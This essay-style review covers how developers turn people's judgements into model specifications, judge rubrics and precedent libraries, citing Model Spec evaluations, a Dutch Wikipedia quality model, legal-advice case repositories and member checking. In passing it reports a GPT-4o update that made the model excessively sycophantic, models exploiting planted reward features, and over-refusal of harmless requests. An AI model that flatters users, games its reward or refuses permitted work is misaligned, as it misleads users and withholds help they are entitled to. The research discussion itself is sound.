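A reason can guide a model in cases that a rule doesn't mention. The participant's worry about discouragement also applies to someone asking about a visa. But a model that has only this reason might give false hope, because promising success is one way to avoid discouraging someone. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make, and that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people outside the model would have no specific boundary to debate. A developer can keep the rule and the reason together, and use the near-miss to show that concern about discouragement doesn't justify hiding a known obstacle.

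### Tests with and without the extra guidance

OpenAI's evaluation offers some evidence that case-specific guidance helps a judge. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 short test conversations. For each response, the judge, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case. In one conversation, a developer has told the model to reply with only a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. According to the note, only a single haiku complies. The judge scores each response five times from 1 to 7, giving a rationale each time, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

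Guo and Wolfe think the Spec should be sufficient in theory, but say, without giving figures, that the notes make the evaluation more accurate in practice. They also have a useful way to check the notes. The researchers compare the verdicts based on the notes with human labels of whether hypothetical responses are compliant. When the two differ, someone reviews the case to see whether the note was wrong, the judge misread it or the human label was mistaken.

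They also suggest that the notes can show where a model already understands the Spec without help. A developer could run the judge with and without the note and look for changed verdicts. In the haiku case, a changed verdict would suggest that the rules about conflicting instructions hadn't been clear enough to the judge.

The published compliance rates range from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They don't show what difference the notes made, because every response was graded with them. GPT-5 Thinking was also the judge, so its lead over the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking (87%) may partly reflect a bias toward answers like its own.

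Studies from earlier steps in the process give mixed results. Examples brought Bhat and colleagues' judge, Sarvam-M, closer to human rankings. An expert's comments helped Ye and Benton's proxy with short stories, but a rubric based on such feedback brought no improvement for research plans. Ashwin and colleagues' models made errors that depended on the speaker, even though every prompt included examples and reasons. In Blair and colleagues' self-driving car study, plain labels worked better than explanations, though the two methods also differed in other ways.

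None of these separates the effect of reasons from the effect of examples. To separate them, a developer could give one judge the same new cases under four sets of instructions: the rule alone, the rule with examples, the rule with reasons, and the rule with both. A fifth set could add irrelevant text of similar length, to check whether longer instructions alone change the scores. The people whose judgements produced the examples would label the new cases, which should include some that resemble an example but deserve the opposite verdict.

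Even good guidance has no effect if training pushes the model toward different behavior. OpenAI's Spec already contained compliant and non-compliant examples when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, as *SpecEval* recounts.

### The collective meaning cycle

Besides helping a model apply a written rule, an example can show people that the rule is wrong. Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues saw this when they built a model to rate the quality of Dutch Wikipedia articles (*Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream*, 2025).

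Dutch editors had labels for the worst and best articles, *beginnetje* and *etalage*. They had discussed the levels in between since 2004 without agreeing on them, and they didn't want to adopt the English scale. So the developers began with a rough five-level scale, from E to A, on which a C article was defined only by its length. They expected the first model to be poor but useful for starting a discussion.

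Editors then reviewed predictions for 100 articles. One thought an article rated C deserved a D because it had too few sources, but admitted that it seemed to meet the criteria. Another wanted to put an article with bad sources at the bottom of E. A third replied that E was for real *beginnetjes*, unless editors could agree on a measurable way to include poor articles. The community had already defined a *beginnetje*, so the question was whether to widen E, the lowest level, to include bad articles too.

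The second version of the scale required at least one source for a D. Three editors labelled each of another 100 articles and disagreed about 56. When they discussed why, they found that some had applied the source requirement very strictly, while older articles might record their sources in an edit comment. They moved the requirement up to C and accepted a general source listed under a heading such as "literature". The developers trained a third model on 160 articles that reflected the new scale and reported 80.8% accuracy across the five levels.

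Editors could also see predictions while they worked, and they posted odd ones on a page named after a Dutch expression for things that don't belong, which the researchers render as "strange ducks". An experienced editor discussed these with the community each week and reported back to the developers. The discussions could end in three ways:

| What editors decide | What changes |
|---|---|
| The guideline is right and the prediction is wrong | The model |
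| Both are wrong | The guideline and the model |
| Both are right | The editors' understanding of the guideline |

Halfaker and colleagues call the wider process the collective meaning cycle. A community's shared understanding shapes its policies, the policies shape more detailed guidelines, and the guidelines shape the model. The model then affects how people work, and when its results surprise them, they revise the guidelines or reconsider what they meant. In the source dispute, reviewing the model's predictions and labelling new articles led editors to rethink where on the scale a source requirement belonged.

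The history since 2004 suggests that concrete predictions helped people agree, but the project also brought a coordinator and regular discussions, and no comparison group had these without a model. The researchers, who include the coordinator, were reporting on their own project.

A chatbot developer could treat the scholarship reply as an unusual case. The model needs correcting if the rule forbids guessing about eligibility, but if the rule permits such guesses, both the rule and the model need to change. If the user had pasted in official criteria that the complainant hadn't seen, showing the complainant the full conversation might be enough.

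Involving the whole community would be harder, because chatbot users don't normally see one another's conversations and can't edit the company's rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI instead surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its Spec, and changed it based on some of the disagreements. A one-off survey can correct a guideline, but it gives respondents less chance to see what the revised rule does and object again.

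Guidance can also become obsolete as models change. OpenAI once advised its models to show their working before answering difficult calculations, and says that newer ones learn to do this through reinforcement learning. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI removed outdated guidance for older models in August 2026. It has also added examples as new concerns arise, for instance on how to acknowledge the feelings of someone with delusions without reinforcing the delusions.

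### Surface features, identifiable speakers and long documents

A model can learn the wrong lesson from good examples. If every acceptable reply in the judge's prompt names a scholarship office, the judge may reward any reply that names one, including "You don't qualify, but here is the office's number." In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments, models generally learned to exploit a planted feature sooner when it already tended to appear in good answers. A developer can add an unacceptable reply that names the office and an acceptable one that doesn't need to. She can also vary the length and tone of the examples so that neither predicts the verdict.

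Quoting participants directly can also reveal who they are. Suppose a participant says that she was the only person from her island to apply for a fellowship, and that the office told her father about the rejection before it told her. People from the island could identify her even without her name. If an editor removes the island and the father, graders won't learn why the office's handling of the news mattered so much to her. The research team could keep the full quotation and give graders a paraphrase that the participant has approved. She should also know whether the developer plans to train on her words, because models sometimes reproduce their training text.

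Examples and explanations also make a specification longer. The Model Spec is already about as long as a short book, and a judge may apply one passage and overlook another. When Zhang and colleagues' judges disagreed about rewriting a Holocaust survivor's account in slang, each cited a different part of the Spec. More examples might have settled that case, but they would have given the judges more passages to choose from.

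An overall compliance score can hide such omissions. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers report results for each behaviour in a specification, or explain why they haven't tested it. "Be honest and transparent" would have separate results for parts such as "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty". Guo and Wolfe's 596 conversations cover 225 parts of the Spec, fewer than three per part, so they could easily miss a rule that a model follows only some of the time. A developer can also shorten what the judge has to read by storing the exemplars separately and retrieving only those closest to the case.

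## Case libraries and decision by precedent

A case library is a searchable collection of judged cases. It can supplement a rule by supplying a few similar cases each time someone applies the rule, or replace a rule that a community has never managed to write down. For the health chatbot, it might contain several hundred requests for survival figures, each with replies that patients accepted or rejected. When a new request arrives, a program retrieves similar cases. A person or a model then selects the ones that apply, and the judgements on those cases settle the new one or at least inform it.

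This way of reasoning is much older than computing. Theologians and lawyers between the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries called it casuistry. They examined the circumstances of a particular case instead of strictly applying a general theory, and later critics rejected the method as open to manipulation. Judges in common-law countries such as the United States still work partly in this way, following earlier decisions in similar cases, sometimes including ones they disagree with. A judge who thinks an earlier case differs in a way that matters can "distinguish" it, which means explaining why its outcome shouldn't govern the new one.

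### Building a library of legal questions

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to build such a library and illustrated it with chatbots that give legal advice. They began with 33 questions, many of them from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of American players asks what legal strategy the company needs. The company offers small in-game purchases, runs advertisements, and collects and sells users' data, which it mentions in its terms of service.

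In August 2023, 20 legal experts from the US and UK, two of them law students, met online in six small workshops. They considered which of five types of reply a chatbot could safely give a member of the public:

| Type of reply | Example for the mobile game |
|---|---|
| Content warning | This question may violate the content policy |
| Refusal | Speak to a professional |
| General answer | Describe your data collection clearly in the terms of service |
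| Specific answer | Laws on children's privacy and Californian consumers' privacy may apply |
| Follow-up question | Is the game mainly for children? |

The experts also explained which facts affected their choice. Feng and colleagues call these facts "dimensions". For the game, the dimensions included whether it operates in states with privacy laws, whether any players are minors, what kind of data the company collects, and whether the advertisers also collect data.

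GPT-4 then wrote new versions of a question by varying one dimension. In three versions of the game question, the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. If people accept a general answer to the first version but want a specific one for the third, this suggests that data sharing matters.

The three published rewrites also narrow the owner's question from legal strategy in general to privacy, advertising and consent. Comparing the rewrites with one another is still reasonable, but if people judged the original differently from a rewrite, the narrower question might be the reason.

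In the last stage, members of the public correct the generated cases and judge the replies. They rate each of the five replies from 1 to 5 on three questions: how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. Each person gives fifteen ratings per case, but the rating task as described doesn't include giving reasons. Two people might give the specific answer a 3 for different reasons, one because the owner could misapply the law and the other because the answer helps a company sell children's data.

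The process is designed to preserve context, yet it ends in commensuration. The library keeps the situation and the facts that experts thought decisive, but it records the public's objections only as points on a scale. Feng and colleagues suggest that cases on which people have no firm view may make weak precedents. An average rating can't identify those cases, because strong disagreement can produce the same average.

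### Past decisions compared with written rules

*Case Repositories* describes a process but doesn't test whether it improves a chatbot's advice. Two of its researchers tested the later steps, in which people or models decide new cases based on old ones. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) used two tasks: deciding whether to keep or remove Reddit comments, and rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5.

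Their program retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one. It compares meaning using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. A person or GPT-4 Turbo then marks each retrieved case as a precedent or not. The most common decision among the precedents becomes the new decision. For example, if moderators removed three of the five comments marked as precedents, the new comment is removed. If there is a tie, the program uses the decision from the closest precedent.

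For comparison, other participants and the same model decided cases from written guidelines. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the moderators' actual decision or the relevant group's average toxicity rating, rounded to a whole number. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate decisions were with precedents than with guidelines.

| Group whose judgements were the standard | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
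|---|---|---|
| People who had seen toxic posts but never been targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had been targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus moderators | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games moderators | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole moderators | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These gains are large, but some are based on little data. The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from one batch of ten comments, with a target of three people per method. If that target was met, a gain of 23.3 points would be seven judgements out of 30.

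The comparison in the toxicity task also gave precedents an advantage. Both groups used the same general guidelines, but the past cases came with each group's own ratings. Part of the gain may therefore come from telling participants what their group thought, and guidelines written by that group could also have told them this.

Chen and Zhang also asked participants for their own decision after they had marked the precedents. These decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions from guidelines in r/AmItheAsshole, but not significantly more accurate in the other four groups. In those four, reading similar cases evidently wasn't enough to make people agree with the moderators or the group, and the improvement came from making the majority of the selected precedents binding.

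A vote among past decisions has an advantage when accuracy is measured by agreement with past practice. If moderators had been harsher on jokes in one dialect, a system that was equally harsh would score well. Matching past practice is useful to a community that wants consistency, but the test can't show whether the community would defend those decisions if asked.

In their abstract, Chen and Zhang say that retrieving more cases helps. Their results, however, show no consistent relationship between the number of cases and accuracy, although accuracy was less predictable when they used only one or three cases.

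### How past cases influence a model

Many systems would put the retrieved cases in a model's prompt and let it decide. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how cases presented this way affect a model's decisions. They used 65 requests under nine paraphrased public policies on matters such as refunds and warranties. Every request was a close call that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. They placed three past cases beside each request, each a near-copy of the request with a few facts changed. They varied the past cases' facts and recorded decisions separately.

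In one request, a customer of the games store Steam wants a refund after owning a game for nine days and playing it for three hours, because an update removed the online mode that the store had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion. All three past cases deserved denial, but for reasons that didn't apply to this customer. One concerned in-game currency, another came from a customer who was banned from the game, and the third came from a customer who had played for 120 hours.

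A lawyer would have found all three past cases too different from the current one to serve as precedent, but the model's decisions matched their outcomes. When the cases were recorded as denials, the model refused the refund on all six tries. When the researchers changed the records to approvals, it approved the refund on all six, and one of its explanations cited "similar past cases".

Across the 65 requests, the model's approval rates were as follows:

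| Recorded decisions | Beside past cases that deserved approval | Beside past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the model's approval rate by about 42 percentage points on average. The facts of those cases had the opposite effect. When the decisions were left out, the approval rate was about 26 points lower beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial. The model approved 55.1% of requests with no past cases, 44.1% with correctly approved cases and 28.7% with correctly denied ones, so correctly decided precedents of either kind made it stricter. GPT-5.6 Luna also showed both effects.

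Three hours of play may look long beside three cases of less than two hours. The drop was about 25 points for requests that human annotators would have approved and 23 for those they would have denied, so the comparison did not mainly affect requests that deserved denial, as a useful correction would have.

Near-copies are probably rare in a real library. When the past cases were variants of a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points, while changing the facts still moved it by 22. Past examples might similarly shift a judge model's score for an acceptable reply about survival figures if the judge reads it beside three excellent ones. A developer can check by having the judge score the reply with and without the three excellent replies.

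### Deciding which similarities count

Precedent depends on similarity, and any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI developers face a problem here that legal theorists have debated for decades. H.L.A. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat before entering a church, as an example to his son. The boy can't tell from the act alone which features to copy, such as which hand his father used. But Hart also thought a rule such as "no vehicles in the park" needs examples to show what counts as a vehicle.

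Ronald Dworkin answered that people interpret a practice through the value it serves, in this case courtesy. Cass Sunstein puts more weight on the cases. He points out that people who disagree about principles can often agree on what to do in a particular situation, which he calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". He also accepts that analogy needs some outside standard of relevance.

Such an agreement can be a weak precedent. The two patients who wanted a day's delay for different reasons could agree that the chatbot should offer one and still disagree about what it should do the next day. Court opinions usually include reasons and more facts than the decision needs, which helps later judges apply them to new cases. Chen and Zhang simplified this step by asking only whether a past case applied, not why.

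Text similarity is a weak standard of relevance. "My mother has cancer and wants to know her chances" is almost identical to "My mother has cancer and doesn't want to know her chances", but the two need different replies. The selection step is supposed to catch such differences, but the person or model selecting cases still needs to know which ones matter.

Researchers on legal reasoning have made the standard explicit. In the definition given by *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), a case is a pair (*F*, *o*), where *F* is a set of factors and *o* is the winning side. Each factor is a relevant fact that favours one side. Adapted to the health chatbot, with "wait" and "give the figures" as the two sides, a precedent and a new case might look like this:

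| | Factors for waiting | Factors for giving the figures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Diagnosis today; hasn't asked for figures | None | Wait |
| New case | Diagnosis today; hasn't asked for figures | Must choose a treatment today | Unknown |

A program can now list the cases' similarities and differences, but someone still has to decide whether the deadline outweighs the other factors. Someone also had to choose the factors, much as an analyst chooses codes, and the shapelessness argument gives reason to doubt that any list of factors will be complete.

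*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) tries to avoid preparing a list of factors in advance. A language model extracts factors from old cases in response to each new one, and a formal method of argument uses them to decide the new case. On invented credit-card applications, this approach beat the baseline only when the new application contained many factors. The researchers conclude that language models can handle a few factors but have trouble as the number grows, which is a concern for anyone building a case library to preserve complicated circumstances.

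Caputo objects that experts choose the dimensions in *Case Repositories*, so the variations may omit what other people would notice. He proposes that members of the public choose principles, such as fairness, and that a model generate cases that apply them. People would then judge the cases and explain their decisions. When people who started from different principles reached the same outcome, the developer would have a precedent they could all accept. Caputo wrote most of the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the *Case Repositories* team.

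His proposal would bring in more people and some of their reasons, but it would remove the experts, and many people wouldn't know that the ages of a game's players affect which laws apply. The model that generates the cases would determine which differences people can consider, in place of the experts. A developer could instead ask both experts and users for dimensions and record who proposed each one.

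### Gaps in the library

Varying one fact at a time misses combinations. It might produce a game with child players and another whose advertisers share data, but not a game with both. If each of the 33 legal questions had five dimensions with three versions each, changing one dimension at a time would produce 495 new cases, while covering every combination would take 8,019. With five replies per case and three rating questions per reply, scoring every reply once would take 120,285 ratings.

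Coverage also depends on who contributes. People who post legal questions on Reddit don't represent everyone with a legal problem. Chen and Zhang wanted to include people who had never seen toxic posts, but they found none among the crowdworkers they screened, so they dropped the group.

A retrieval program returns the nearest cases even if none is close. In Chen and Zhang's method, if a reviewer says none of the 15 retrieved cases applies, the system treats them as tied and still adopts the decision from the nearest one. A developer could instead have the system fall back on the written rule or ask a person, and then add the new judgement to the library.

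### Outdated, conflicting and mistaken precedents

Precedents can become outdated even if their text stays the same. In 1993 Sunstein used *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling, as an example of a fixed point in American law, and the Court overturned it in 2022. In the legal library, a judgement on the mobile game could become wrong when another state passes a privacy law. Chen and Zhang checked that the Reddit communities' guidelines hadn't changed significantly over the period they studied, but a working library would need regular checks of this kind. Recording the date of each judgement and the law or policy it relied on would help a developer find the cases to review.

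Updating is harder if a model has trained on the cases, because deleting a record doesn't change the model. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) extends deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI that trains models to reason about written safety rules. It uses cases that show correct and incorrect behaviour, and applies reinforcement learning to the model's own reasoning. The paper reports less harmful behaviour and fewer refusals of harmless requests. However, the model may have generated the cases, and unless people review them, they represent the model's judgement instead of a community's.

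Precedents can also conflict. Courts have a hierarchy for resolving this, and Congress can often pass a law to overrule a court's reading of a statute. Chen and Zhang use a majority vote and acknowledge that a conflict in a real court would call for further deliberation. Under this rule, if nine retrieved judgements come from patients who want figures immediately and six from patients who want to wait, the result is to give the figures immediately, even if the new user has said that she wants to wait.

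Someone also needs authority to correct mistakes in the library. Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the decisions in a library and had a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts before showing it. They wanted to cut the effect of the reversed decisions by at least 70%, but the estimated reductions were 31% to 50%, and none was statistically clear. A further analysis suggested that the check removed most of the distortion caused by the reversed decisions but introduced errors of its own.

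Such a check makes sense for refunds, because written rules provide a standard for judging the earlier decision. It is less suitable when the library exists to record what patients find considerate, because a model that decided those cases again from the facts would replace the patients' judgement with its own. The developer could use disagreements to choose cases for review and let patients decide whether to change the earlier decisions, but she would still have to settle which patients can overrule a decision that others made.

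## Testing whether the translation kept the meaning

Patients can overrule a rule or rubric only if they can find out that it misrepresents them. The available tests check different steps between the interview and the score, so a rubric can pass one test and fail another.

### Three kinds of validity

Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, apply three kinds of validity to a definition before anyone builds a rubric from it. The same questions work for a finished rule or rubric:

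| Kind | Question | Invented failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look reasonable? | A rubric measures consideration by counting the words "sorry" and "understand", and patients say that isn't what they meant |
| Content validity | Does it cover the most important parts of the concept, and nothing outside it? | A criterion on pace penalises survival figures that come too early but not figures that come too late |
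| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measurements? | The chatbot earns points for asking before it gives figures, so it learns to question everyone, including a user who must choose a treatment today |

Face validity is the quickest kind of validity to check and the easiest to pass. A patient who was given their own news too early may approve the criterion on pace without noticing that it doesn't cover news that comes too late. To check consequential validity, the developer has to look at what the model does after training.

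### Workshops on the meaning of "erasure"

Nguyen and colleagues tested the definition of "erasure" that Corvi and colleagues published in 2025. It describes erasure as speech that disempowers a social group by treating people as more alike than they are, which entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy has 12 patterns, such as denying that a group suffered, conflating two groups, and shutting a group out.

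The researchers held six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 people, whom they paid $75 each. Participants worked through these tasks:

1. They described experiences similar to a few examples, before hearing the word "erasure".
2. They proposed their own definitions and wrote examples.
3. They labelled short statements as erasure, harmful but not erasure, or not harmful, and discussed their reasons.
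4. They read and annotated the published definition and patterns.
5. They discussed longer scenarios involving AI systems.

Participants largely confirmed the definition. They too described erasure as something that affects social groups and reinforces disadvantage, and many of their examples matched the taxonomy. One participant recalled identifying as Taiwanese and hearing the reply "you're a Chinese guy". But they gave no examples of six of the 12 patterns, and only agreed that these were erasure after reading them. That agreement is weak evidence, because Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people who saw the definition tended to say it looked reasonable.

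The labelling task revealed more disagreement with the definition. Participants often labelled "No straight people are allowed here" as harmful but not as erasure, because straight people are the dominant group. They didn't label a women-only event as erasure, but changed their answer when the announcement told trans women to make their own spaces, because this denied that trans women are women. They also asked whether it matters who is speaking, and who the speaker is when an AI system produces the sentence.

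Participants described four kinds of erasure that the taxonomy covered poorly or not at all:

- **Controlling the narrative.** Someone leaves out or compresses information until a misleading account becomes the accepted one.
- **Patterns across many outputs.** A system writes about a heterosexual couple every time someone asks for a love story.
- **Uncredited contributions.** A company repackages mahjong and sells it as an original creation.
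- **Dismissive labels.** People call someone an "anti-vaxxer" or "MAGA" so that they don't have to listen.

The love stories are a particular problem for training because a rubric usually scores one reply at a time. Each story could pass, and the reward would never reflect that other couples are missing. A developer would have to score a batch of stories together to detect this.

The workshops leave some doubt about how widely people share these views. Participants were mostly aged 25 to 34 and leaned liberal, and about half used AI professionally. Four of the six researchers had helped write the definition they were testing, though the paper says one of them stayed out of the coding to avoid bias. The researchers built no classifier or rubric from the results, so the study can't show whether judgments made with one would match the participants' own.

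### Returning results to participants

Qualitative researchers have long checked their work by returning it to the people they interviewed, a practice called member checking. The material they return determines what they can learn. Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016) write in *Member checking* that a participant can confirm that her transcript is accurate, but this doesn't test the analysis. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, 7 of 31 participants checked their transcripts, and none of their changes affected the analysis.

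Birt and colleagues instead returned findings to people newly diagnosed with melanoma, in a four-page summary of their interviews with quotations and space for comments. This lets participants object to an interpretation, but they might not. Birt and colleagues cite a concern that patients may accept whatever a researcher says, as they accept a doctor's decisions. In *Clinician perspectives on the process of change*, 10 of 12 participants replied to a summary by email, and all 10 confirmed it without suggesting changes. Two of the 12 were also principal investigators of the study.

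Participants may find it easier to object when they work on the analysis themselves. For *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, a study of Indigenous people's experiences in British Columbia, six participants arranged concepts with the researchers using coloured paper and markers. As a result, the researchers revised concepts that didn't match participants' experiences and merged others.

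*Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* argues that journal reviewers shouldn't require member checking, because participants are often poorly prepared to assess findings that combine many people's answers and leave out the context. The woman in the medical example can say whether "controlling the pace of bad news" describes her complaint, but not whether it describes another patient's.

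The people who check the findings may also not be the people who supplied them. Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026), in *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, returned findings to 88 people in and around a national park in Vietnam, 52 of whom (59%) were new to the study. The paper's table lists 46%, which seems to be an average of the percentages for each group. Newcomers can say whether a finding fits their village, but not whether the researchers understood the earlier interviews.

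Someone who agrees with a theme may not approve of a criterion based on it. The woman might agree that people want to decide how much they learn, and still hate a reply with the question, "Would you like to know how many months you probably have left?" The reply earns the points because the question comes before any figures. To find this problem, a developer has to show her some replies along with their scores.

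Experts can also compare each rule with the quotations behind it, as outside reviewers did for STELA. This can catch a change of wording, such as when a complaint about "too many assumptions" becomes a ban on all assumptions. But reviewers can't notice a concern that the analyst never quoted, and they may misread a remark the same way she did.

### Asking participants to judge new responses

A held-out test checks a rubric against responses that nobody used to write it. For the health chatbot, it could work as follows:

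1. The developer sets aside new replies, including many that patients will probably reject.
2. The patients she interviewed judge these replies and give reasons, without seeing the rubric or its scores.
3. A person who didn't help write the rubric applies it to the same replies, and a judge model does so separately.
4. The developer compares the verdicts, using kappa as well as percentages, and reports groups of patients separately if they disagree.

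Including both a person and a judge model helps her find the fault:

| Patients | Person using the rubric | Judge model using the rubric | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the reply | Accepts it | Accepts it | The rubric |
| Reject the reply | Rejects it | Accepts it | The judge model |
| Disagree with one another | Accepts or rejects it | Accepts or rejects it | One verdict can't represent them all |

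Blair and colleagues had participants label new cases, but used the labels to test personal reward models rather than a rubric. Johnson and colleagues tested community rubrics on new images, but the workshop participants didn't grade those images. For future work, Nguyen and colleagues suggest having participants look for an instrument's false positives and false negatives. None of these studies compares the results of applying a finished rubric with new judgements from the people whose remarks it was based on.

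*RubricBench* (2026) separates a rubric's faults from a judge's. Two people experienced in evaluating language models used rubrics to choose between pairs of responses. They matched the benchmark's preference labels 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, and 61% with rubrics written by a model. Gemini's accuracy fell from 83% to 54% with the same switch. Since the people also did badly with the model-written rubrics, replacing the judge would not have solved the problem. But the two annotators hadn't supplied the original preferences, so they couldn't say what a rubric had left out.

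The test also needs plenty of bad replies, as Johnson and colleagues' deformed canes showed. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked feedback on faulty computer programs. Most accepted over 96% of the good feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the bad. A judge that accepted 96% of good replies and caught 25% of bad ones would agree with patients about 89% of the time on a set of 90 good replies and 10 bad ones, even though it missed most of the replies they rejected. With 50 of each, it would agree about 60% of the time.

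A judge can also agree with patients while ignoring the rubric, if it already favors similar answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested for this by reversing the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations and leaving the responses unchanged. The judge should have reversed its verdicts, but did so for only 16.8% of responses by one model and 32.2% of those by another. Rates this low suggest that the judge often made little use of the criterion, although perfect reversal may be too much to expect. For example, a reply that contains no survival figures satisfies neither "asks before giving figures" nor "gives figures without asking".

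Patients could also compare replies in pairs, which may reveal differences that scores don't show. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that people preferred the output designed to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. All eight judge models in the study identified the better output more reliably by comparing outputs than by scoring them with a rubric.

### Criteria that change during grading

If patients disagree with a rubric, its writer may have misunderstood them, or the patients may have changed their minds. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes that people make to their criteria as they grade. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what those criteria are.

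In their study, nine developers used a tool that suggests criteria and turns them into automatic checks. Most developers graded a model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake. Two at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later required only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of these two developers twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

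A rubric fixed beforehand would not have matched what these nine developers came to want, and some of their own grades didn't match it either. When asked whether the automatic checks matched their grades, the developers gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

The later criteria aren't necessarily better. The developers who moved from "all" to "most" may have realised what they needed, or they may have become used to the model's mistakes. A researcher could test this by showing half the participants good replies first and the other half bad replies first. If the people who started with bad replies ended up with laxer criteria, seeing those replies first would have lowered their standards.

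In the 2026 version of *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, ten experts and ten lay users wrote criteria for answers about nutrition or mathematics, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three outputs. Some changes corrected a real omission, as when a dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an output recommended it. Others seemed to copy what an output happened to do, such as stating immediately whether a cereal was a good choice. The paper raises the question of whether such changes are drift or overfitting to the outputs people saw.

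Before they saw any outputs, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions. Afterwards, they added or revised only 0.6, while the average number of criteria about the answer's clarity rose from 0 to 4.2. They may already have written all the criteria they wanted about follow-up questions. But a developer who collected criteria only after showing them outputs could have missed much of what they wanted a chatbot to ask, so it is safer to collect criteria at both points and keep both versions.

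A judge's reading of a fixed criterion can drift too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this semantic drift when it happens during training, and proposes scoring a fixed set of responses again as training proceeds:

drift = 1 − correlation between the current scores and the original scores

According to the survey, researchers still have to validate this measure. The measure also misses uniform changes. If the judge starts scoring every response one point higher, the correlation is still 1 and the measured drift is 0. A developer should therefore also check the average score and compare the scores with human judgements kept out of training.

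### Who can reject a translation, and how often to ask

Participants can find a fault without having the power to change anything. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately didn't give their participants full authority over the definition. The researchers proposed adding uncredited contributions to the taxonomy, but left dismissive labels as an open question because the labels refer to political positions rather than marginalised groups. Birt and colleagues also ask who has the final say over an interpretation.

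One way to divide this authority is by the kind of claim. The woman should be able to reject the claim that a rule represents what she told the interviewer. She has less right to decide how a chatbot treats everyone, including her brother. A doctor, for example, may know that some delays are dangerous. The developer could have good reasons to keep a rule the woman rejects, but should then stop presenting it as what she asked for.

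Repeated checks require money and, more importantly, participants' time. The erasure workshops cost $1,725 in payments and took 46 hours of participants' time to examine one concept. If each of STELA's 38 rules needed as much, payments would come to $65,550, which a large developer could afford, but participants would have to give 1,748 hours.

The work can also be upsetting. Participants in the erasure workshops read racist and sexist statements, and the researchers offered them breaks and a debriefing. Someone interviewed about cancer may be much more ill when a summary arrives months later, or may have recovered and not want a reminder. *Exploring right ventricular function applicability in a prediction model*, a study of premature babies, planned to let parents check their transcripts but not the analysis. The researchers didn't want to take up parents' time after a long hospital stay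 or remind them of it, and they expected to lose contact with some of them.

A developer could reduce the burden by asking each person at the first interview whether and how often they want to hear from her again. She could also recruit new patients for some of the later rounds. These new patients could judge whether the chatbot's replies suit them, but only the original patients could say whether she had understood their interviews.
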